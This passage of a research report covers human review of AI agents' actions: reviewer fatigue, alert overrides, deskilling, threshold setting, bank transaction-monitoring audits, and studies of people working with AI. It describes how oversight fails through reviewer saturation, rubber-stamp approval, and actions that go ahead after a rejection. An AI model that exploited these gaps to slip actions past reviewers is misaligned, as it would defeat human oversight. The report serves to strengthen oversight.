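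An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, did find a small decline. Over the first 100 cases, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The study did not count cancers that the readers missed.

The English specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. A reviewer who works through a list of refunds in the same way is more like them than like Mackworth's clock watchers. A person supervising a self-driving car, who has to wait for something to go wrong, is more like the clock watchers, and so is a reviewer who must answer each request at once because an agent is waiting.

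### Alerts that are usually wrong

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription could cause an allergic reaction or interact badly with another drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Researchers often attribute overrides to alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more they see it.

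A high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue. In the day's queue above, 98% of the flagged actions are safe, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 98% of the flags. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit, leading clinicians to overlook the correct ones. To detect this, a hospital has to check whether individual overrides were justified.

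*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study could not establish that the number of alerts caused these differences, and the shifts with the most alerts may have differed in other ways.

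Clinicians sometimes override more specific alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts. The rate was 60% when the patient had been prescribed such a painkiller before and 4% otherwise, so clinicians were apparently considering the patient's history rather than dismissing alerts by reflex.

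Sorting alerts by severity may also help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the label alone does not explain the difference. The hospital issued 52,146 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions, and it could probably have dropped most of the reminders.

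Users of AI agents can also turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports it examined. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring exposes them to the decline that Mackworth found. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the unusual cases that reach the operator need more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the job by hand,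 but their successors would not have. A very reliable system may need more spending on training because its operators get so little practice.

A recent test of the claim about skills comes from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to about 22%, according to early figures in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. This would be a large loss of skill, but *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution because the study was observational. For example, the patients examined without AI may have been different after the change, or the doctors may have been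 busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
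|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured unaided work while doctors were also using AI in other examinations, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss either. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included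 only six doctors.

All three studies test a mild version of Bainbridge's claim, because the doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves. A clerk who only approves an agent's refunds no longer does the work being reviewed, and might lose more skill.

### Modelling a reviewer who tires

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it oversight saturation when agents produce more than people can properly check, and warns that this can go unnoticed until something fails. Several researchers have tried to account for reviewers' limited capacity in the rule for escalating cases.

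The simplest way to avoid overloading reviewers is to cap the number of cases each person gets. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeCCaF. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to keep the expected cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's limit. It can learn from records in which only one person reviewed each case, which is what most workplaces have. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts and synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The simulation limited the analysts' workloads but did not model fatigue, so their accuracy did not fall as they reviewed more cases.

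*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for changes in a reviewer's performance as cases accumulate. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to a person and learns when to send another. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON did better than earlier methods on four image datasets. On one of them, its accuracy score across all levels of coverage was 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the best alternative. When the simulated people hardly tired, however, dividing the work between person and model was no better than leaving it all to one of them.

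The simulated people also made errors that depended only on their workload. Bondi and colleagues found that real people tend to fail on the same pictures as the model, so FALCON's gains would probably be smaller with real reviewers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied these ideas to the approval of an AI agent's actions. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer checked every action above the threshold. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

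r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points with each further case, and from about the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five.

As the share of escalated actions rises, the share of dangerous actions that get through first falls and then rises again.

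| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan says, the curve follows from the assumed fatigue. Every safe action the reviewer checks early uses up attention and pushes a later case into the period when the reviewer is tired. A rough calculation without the data gives nearly the same result. The formula implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about half of the dangerous actions in 125 reviews if those actions were spread evenly through the queue. The overall levels are unrealistic for most workplaces, since two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous.

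Turan also reports that three reviewers played by a language model often disagreed about which actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turan had prompted one reviewer to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Such differences are partly a result of the prompts, so they are weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

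In this model, escalating more cases does harm only because the reviewer sees safe cases before dangerous ones. If the reviewer could take the most suspicious cases first, the extra cases would come last and could not make the earlier decisions worse. A bank can sort a day's fraud alerts this way. Sorting is harder when an agent has to wait for each review, because the reviewer then has to take requests roughly as they arrive.

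The result also depends on how fast people tire. Turan's simulated reviewer loses 80 percentage points of accuracy over 40 cases. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no fall over 200 cases. If accuracy fell that slowly or not at all, escalating more cases would do much less harm than in Turan's simulation, and might do none. Turan proposes measuring how real reviewers' accuracy changes as they approve more agent actions, and knows of no study that has done so.

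## How are thresholds set and checked in working systems?

Banks have long set review thresholds because they have to look for money laundering among far more payments than people could read. Software checks each customer's transactions against rules, such as a limit on weekly cash deposits, and raises an alert when the transactions trigger a rule. An investigator then closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

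Most alerts are false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of US banks, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. Swift, the international payments network, estimates that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false alarms. None of these figures measures how much laundering the rules missed.

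### Before the system acts alone

A new system can start in shadow mode, scoring real cases while people still decide all of them. A shop that ran its refund agent this way for a few months would have a confidence score and a clerk's decision for every request. After checking a sample of the clerks' decisions, the shop could calculate a first threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. It should then test that threshold on a second set of cases, because the threshold that performs best on one set of past data probably does so partly by luck.

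Banks do something similar with old data. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), tells banks with automated systems to test their rules before launch, using past transactions where appropriate. Banking Today's *GRC Corner* (2025) describes a bank that trained a model on a year of alerts and their review results, then tested and adjusted it over six months. The bank first used the model to rank new alerts so that investigators could start with the riskiest, with the long-term goal of letting it close low-risk alerts without review.

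A model that only ranks alerts is a cautious first release because investigators still see every alert, so a bad score delays a case without losing it. The model is trained only on transactions that the older rules flagged, however, so it can learn which alerts are false but not what those rules missed.

*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, describes another bank where a model gives each alert a second risk score. Investigators review the high-risk alerts, and the software closes the low-risk ones. Staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage that the software closed wrongly.

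Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from one class towards another. For example, a good record on $40 refunds would not justify letting a shop's agent cancel subscriptions without review. Jarmak also warns that an action can still go ahead after a review has recorded its rejection. Before release, the shop should reject a few test refunds and check that no money leaves the account.

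### Testing both sides of the line

Once a threshold is in use, a bank can check whether to move it by examining cases that only just trigger an alert (above-the-line testing) and cases that only just fail to (below-the-line testing). CBUAE describes raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring the output. The number of alerts shows how much work a move would create or save, but investigators have to review a sample of the extra alerts to find out whether they are useful.

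Suppose a bank flags customers who receive more than $50,000 from abroad in a week. Last quarter, 400 customers received between $50,000 and $60,000, and investigators filed reports on 32 of them. Another 1,000 received between $40,000 and $50,000 and were not flagged. Investigators examine 200 of these, chosen at random, and file 4 reports, which suggests that examining the whole group would lead to about 20.

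| Move | Investigations per quarter | Reports per quarter | Investigations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the line to $60,000 | 400 fewer | 32 fewer | 12.5 |
| Lower the line to $40,000 | 1,000 more | about 20 more | 50 |

The bank should lower the threshold if it is willing to do 50 investigations to get one more report, and raise it if a report isn't worth 12.5 investigations. The estimate for the lower group is rough, because 4 reports in a sample of 200 are compatible with anything from about 5 to 50 in the full 1,000.

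U.S. Bank ran such tests for years and did not act on the results. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes office, describes how the bank capped the number of alerts its software produced. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and an employee noted that staffing alone determined how many alerts they worked. From 2007, staff sampled cases just below the caps. In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions led to a suspicious activity report. The industry survey's average for alerts above the threshold was about 4%. Even allowing for large differences between banks and rules, the caps were clearly far too tight.

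Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. It later re-examined some of what the caps had excluded from review, mostly over six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million. FinCEN also penalised a bank executive whom subordinates and regulators had warned about the caps.

US regulators fined Bank of America more than $1.21 billion in October 2026. *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (Legal 500, 2026), a law firm's account, reports that the bank's own tests repeatedly found reportable activity below its thresholds. When the bank finally lowered them, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need about 750 more staff. Lower thresholds also achieve little if nobody investigates the alerts. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means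 For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that 200,000 of the bank's alerts had no investigator in 2024.

Legal 500 notes that for most of the period Bank of America had no objective limit on how many misses it would tolerate. Setting such a limit before the test makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. The bank in the example could decide in advance to lower its threshold whenever more than 3% of sampled cases below it lead to a report.

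### Selective outcomes and random audits

A bank that examines only its alerts can count its false alarms but not the laundering it missed. If reports fall, there may be less laundering or the rules may have stopped catching it, and the bank's records look the same either way. This problem, called selective outcomes, also affects shops, because customers rarely complain about refunds they should not have received.

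Below-the-line testing only partly solves the problem because it covers only cases near the threshold. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank let non-customers send cash through a large money transmitter at its branches, but its monitoring software did not cover those transfers. A review covering six months found more than $12 million in suspicious transactions involving the transmitter. An audit therefore has to sample from all activity, including cases the system never scored.

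In a random audit, people examine a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone, as if it had escalated them. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n such cases contain no error is

(1 − p)^n.

If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 cases is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A shop that audits 3,000 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. For any audit that finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The table assumes five minutes per case.

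| Cases audited without an error | Error rate is probably below | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 250,000 hours |

Checking the cases in the last row would take one person about 140 years of work. Suppose a system handles 10 million cases a year without review, and one in a million causes a disaster. There would be about ten disasters a year, but an audit of 3,000 cases would have only a 0.3% chance of including one. The audit also depends on auditors recognising errors. If they miss 30%, as people did with rare targets in the laboratory, an audit of 3,000 cases that finds no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.14% instead of 0.1%.

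Random audits are good for finding ordinary mistakes but nearly useless for finding very rare, severe ones. An organisation can test for those directly with constructed cases, or require approval for any action that could cause them. Jarmak's scheme for widening an agent's authority keeps a permanent minimum of required approvals, however good the agent's record.

### Measuring the reviewers

Reviewers' decisions also need checking. In *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023), the HKMA tells banks to have someone independent regularly review the quality and consistency of decisions to close alerts. Crowley and Priamursky describe how Bank of America's software automatically released payments that matched an alert an analyst had cleared as false, so one wrong clearance could let through every similar payment afterwards.

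Many organisations could easily report how often reviewers approve or override the system, but these rates show little about whether the review helps. In the refund example, the reviewer saw 100 large refunds, 8 of them wrong, and refused 16. The table compares that reviewer with two others who also refused 16.

| Reviewer | Wrong refunds stopped | Good refunds refused | Wrong decisions after review |
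|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 8 of 8 | 8 of 92 | 8 |
| The reviewer in the example | 6 of 8 | 10 of 92 | 12 |
| Refuses at random | about 1 of 8 | about 15 of 92 | about 22 |

All three have an override rate of 16%. Approval rates are no better at distinguishing careful review from careless review. A perfect reviewer would approve 92 of the 100 refunds, and someone who clicked "approve" without reading would approve all 100.

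Planted errors measure detection directly. The shop adds known bad refunds to the queue and counts how many the reviewer stops. A safeguard cancels any the reviewer approves. The shop needs a fair number of planted errors to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer stops 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The estimate may also be too high, because planted errors can be more obvious than real ones, and because adding them makes errors more common, which tends to make people more willing to report them.

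A second method is duplicate blind review, in which two people judge the same case without seeing each other's decision. The simple rate of agreement can be misleading, because two graders who pass everything always agree. In Jarmak's example, two graders agree on 90 of 100 items, both passing 85 and both failing 5. Each passes 90 items in total, so they would agree on about 82 by chance.

Comparing which errors each reviewer found is more useful. Suppose one finds 30 bad refunds in a batch, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the bad refunds in the batch, there are about 24/0.6 = 40, of which the two together found 36 and missed 4. This assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult cases, as Bondi and colleagues' results suggest people may,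 the true total is higher.

Neither method shows whether review improves the results. To find out, the shop has to count how many decisions review corrects and how many it spoils. In the refund example, it corrected 6 and spoiled 10. An expert could make these judgments on a sample of the overridden refunds, without knowing what the agent proposed or what the reviewer decided.

### Scoring an agent together with its reviewers

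Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing an agent and its review process as one system. Their method, READY, calculates the share of cases that end up right as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases it escalates. READY uses one set of cases to find the threshold that reaches a target for R at the lowest cost. It then freezes the threshold and tests it on new cases. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range for R is above the target.

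The researchers tried this with 16 agents and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the questions to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. The main target was 76%, but each threshold had to reach 81% on the first half, because a threshold can do well by chance on the questions used to choose it. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this 5-point margin met their target on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

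The table shows six of the agents. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still qualify.

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone (first half) | Cases escalated | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76% |
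| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Does not qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only usable threshold was one that escalated every case. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% in the test, but the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Higher targets required much more review, and at a target of 85%, every agent had to escalate more than 90% of its cases.

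Nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, whichever agent escalated them and however hard they were. The results depend heavily on this figure. Even the least demanding agent needed reviewers who were right 66% of the time to qualify, and Bondi and colleagues' participants managed 58.4% on the pictures their model deferred. At that accuracy, none of the 16 agents would have qualified. Clinicians may well do much better on hospital records, but the study did not test this. READY can use measured reviewer accuracy, so the obvious next step is to have clinicians answer the escalated questions.

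### Setting the threshold by workload

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold by first choosing how much work to escalate. A small, cheap model carries out tasks on a computer and hands the difficult ones to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. No people are involved, but the same method could set a threshold for human review.

The researchers first ran the small model on 99 reference tasks and recorded its internal activity when it succeeded and when it failed. A new task gets a higher score the more the model's activity resembles its activity on the tasks it failed. To hand over a quarter of tasks at the start, LEASH sets the first threshold at the score that a quarter of the reference tasks exceeded. It scores each reference task with a version of the method fitted to other tasks, because scores on tasks used for fitting would look better than they should.

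A second threshold applies after every step. For half of all tasks to be handed over in total, it has to catch

(0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 1/3

of those that remain. LEASH sets this threshold from each task's highest score. A threshold based on single steps would usually escalate too many tasks, because a long task has many chances to cross it.

With the best of four small models, LEASH completed 193 of 262 test tasks (73.66%) and cost 19.2% less than Opus 5 alone, which completed 191 (72.90%). The two-task difference could easily be chance, so the useful result is the saving. The scores helped, since handing over the same share of tasks at random gave a success rate of 61.72%. But LEASH also kept checking the stronger model after the handover and sometimes made it reconsider. Without those checks, the success rate was 67.94%, so the thresholds alone did not match Opus 5.

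The target was to escalate 50% of tasks, but the actual share ranged from 43% to 64% across the four small models. If human reviewers handled the escalated tasks, a team that expected to be busy 80% of the time at the 50% target would have more work than hours at 64%.

A quantile also fixes only the amount of review, not the number of errors left among the cases the system keeps. U.S. Bank's alert caps had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues could count the remaining errors because their benchmark scores every task, but a company would need random audits. They tested LEASH on only one benchmark, and they point out that its score estimates whether the small model will fail, not whether the stronger model will do better. Whether people would do better on the escalated tasks is also untested.

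### Revising a threshold

The banks that HKMA studied reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months. Some also reviewed them after events such as a surge in alerts, a new product or a new laundering method. In its 2023 guidance, HKMA asks banks to include thresholds that produce no alerts in these reviews, because they may be set too high. It also treats a long backlog as a possible sign of badly designed thresholds or too few staff.

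A yearly review is probably too slow for AI agents, because companies replace the underlying models more often than that, and *Act or Escalate?* found very different implicit thresholds even within one family of models. Chatrath and colleagues set out what an organisation must redo after each kind of change. If it changes only its target, its costs or its estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, it can recalculate the threshold from existing records. If it changes what counts as a right answer, it can usually rescore the old runs. If the model, the agent's tools or the type of case changes materially, it must run the agent again. It also needs new test cases if it changes a threshold after seeing the test results.

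Staff changes are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If a shop's new reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, its best refund threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75, but the shop will learn this only if it measures the reviewers' accuracy.

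## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

People working with an AI usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than they are. When the people are more accurate, the combination does better than the AI alone and sometimes better than the people alone too. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an AI advised people who made the decisions. A few experiments instead let the AI decide some cases and gave the rest to people, and these had better results.

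### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues run an automated meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, which adds new studies as they appear. The October 2026 release covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and pools 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two ways of doing a task) from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

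The number g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If g is 0.53, people with AI average about 75, which is higher than the scores of roughly 70% of the people working alone. If the AI averages 80 by itself and g is −0.35, people using it average 76.5.

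*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of almost entirely different studies, found similar results. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. This shortfall was 0.27 for decisions between fixed options, which would include approving or refusing a refund. On tasks such as writing or making images, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.19, though this could have been chance.

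The result depended strongly on which partner was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both patterns while keeping the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
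| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who did little better than guessing on hotel reviews had no good reason to overrule the AI.

In the 2026 data, people gained a lot from AI when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when they were stronger themselves. When people are stronger, the combination must outperform people alone to beat the stronger partner, so the large gain of 0.46 reported above for those cases may not carry over to generative AI.

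### How far to trust the averages

The experiments differ so much that neither average is a good forecast for any one workplace. About 94% of the variation in the 2026 synergy results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The synergy figure is also based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20.

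Comparing the combination with whichever of the two scores higher alone also makes synergy look somewhat rarer than it is. If people and the AI are about equally good, the higher scorer in a small experiment has probably been a little lucky, which makes its score harder to match. This matters less when the AI is far ahead.

AI models searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and may have made mistakes. A model from another company checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched the originals for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked small samples themselves. These checks were too small to rule out errors, but the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand, reached the same conclusion.

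Most of the experiments also measured only average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that people who lower the average may still be worth involving if they prevent a few very serious errors.

A larger problem here is that these experiments mostly tested assistance, not review. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as if the shop's clerk decided all 1,000 refunds with the agent's suggestion on the screen. With a review threshold, the clerk sees only 100 of them. A clerk who is worse than the agent on average could still improve the results if the agent escalates the refunds that the clerk handles better.

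### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they updated in August 2026, tested this arrangement on fact-checking. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they are told x. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when x is below. With calibrated probabilities, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. People should therefore decide a case when

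V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

V(x) replaces the single reviewer accuracy q in the threshold formula with a separate accuracy for each level of the AI's confidence. The rule leaves out the time people spend reviewing. Including it would shrink the range of cases worth giving them.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, not on the wording or on which other cases the AI has kept. If so, one experiment in which people always see that probability is enough to predict the accuracy of any policy for sharing the work. The researchers ran that experiment first, then tested the predictions in a second one.

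In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance at $20. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had recalibrated its probability estimates. People who saw those estimates were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, but people and the AI did well on different statements.

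| Probability of "true" shown to people | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI.

In the second experiment, in September 2024, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. Under the two policies with automation, the AI decided the statements for which its confidence was high, and people decided the rest.

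| Policy | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases | Only the average for the cases they get | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
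| People decide everything | Only the average for all cases | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy for dividing statements between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, so the two together did better than either alone. The gain came from dividing the statements well, since showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. When people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but only to roughly the AI's own level.

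The gain also took a lot of human time. Under the best policy, people spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero. For 1,000 statements, that is about five and a half hours of work for 16 more right answers, or 21 minutes each. That would be worth spending to decide whether to delete a customer's records, but not to decide on a $5 refund.

A more sophisticated policy would have added little accuracy. The researchers built a statistical model that combined each person's estimate with the AI's as well as they could, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The best policy came within half a percentage point of that without asking people about cases where the AI was confident.

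Fact-checking is unusually well suited to escalating uncertain cases to people. Among statements with the same true answer, people's unaided estimates correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), so people could often settle statements that the AI could not. Escalation helps less, and may not help at all, when people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, as they did with the animal photographs in Bondi and colleagues' study.

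### When the AI improves

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They gave it web access, ran it on 5,000 of the statements, and combined its probabilities with the V(x) they had measured in 2024.

| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
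| AI decides confident cases and people the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements given to people under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from involving people fell from more than two percentage points to less than half a point. About one statement in seven would still go to people, but most of those lie near the edge of the range, where people barely beat the AI. Giving people the final say on every statement, which made almost no difference with GPT-4o, would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

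Even the small remaining gain may be an overestimate, because nobody tested people working with Sol. The estimate assumes that a statement on which Sol is 50% sure is no harder for people than one on which GPT-4o was 50% sure. But Sol had already searched the web, so a person with the same search engine would probably find less to add. The dataset also contains errors. When the researchers checked 20 statements that Sol was marked wrong on, the dataset's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12. If that share is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

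A company could repeat this calculation for each new model. It would need an up-to-date V(x) for its own reviewers and the new model's calibrated probabilities on a set of cases with known answers. If the company keeps its old threshold after switching to a better model, its reviewers may make the results worse.

### Why people fall short of the AI

The fact-checkers trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how each person combined their own evidence with the AI's probability. When people made every decision, correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 of a possible 2.2 percentage points. Correcting the weight they gave to the AI would have added only 0.1.

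People also made less effort when the AI gave a confident answer. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. On statements the AI rated as probably false, showing its probability made people's own judgments about 2.7 points less accurate, apparently because they had looked into the statements less. Across all statements, the loss was close to zero, so reduced effort did much less damage than overconfidence.

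An experiment with professional radiologists points to other causes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released as a working paper in 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was a 2019 research model that used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive diagnosis, so the researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

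The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their average performance. The average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did take its probabilities into account. Their performance improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but worsened when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment incorrectly.

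The researchers found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own.

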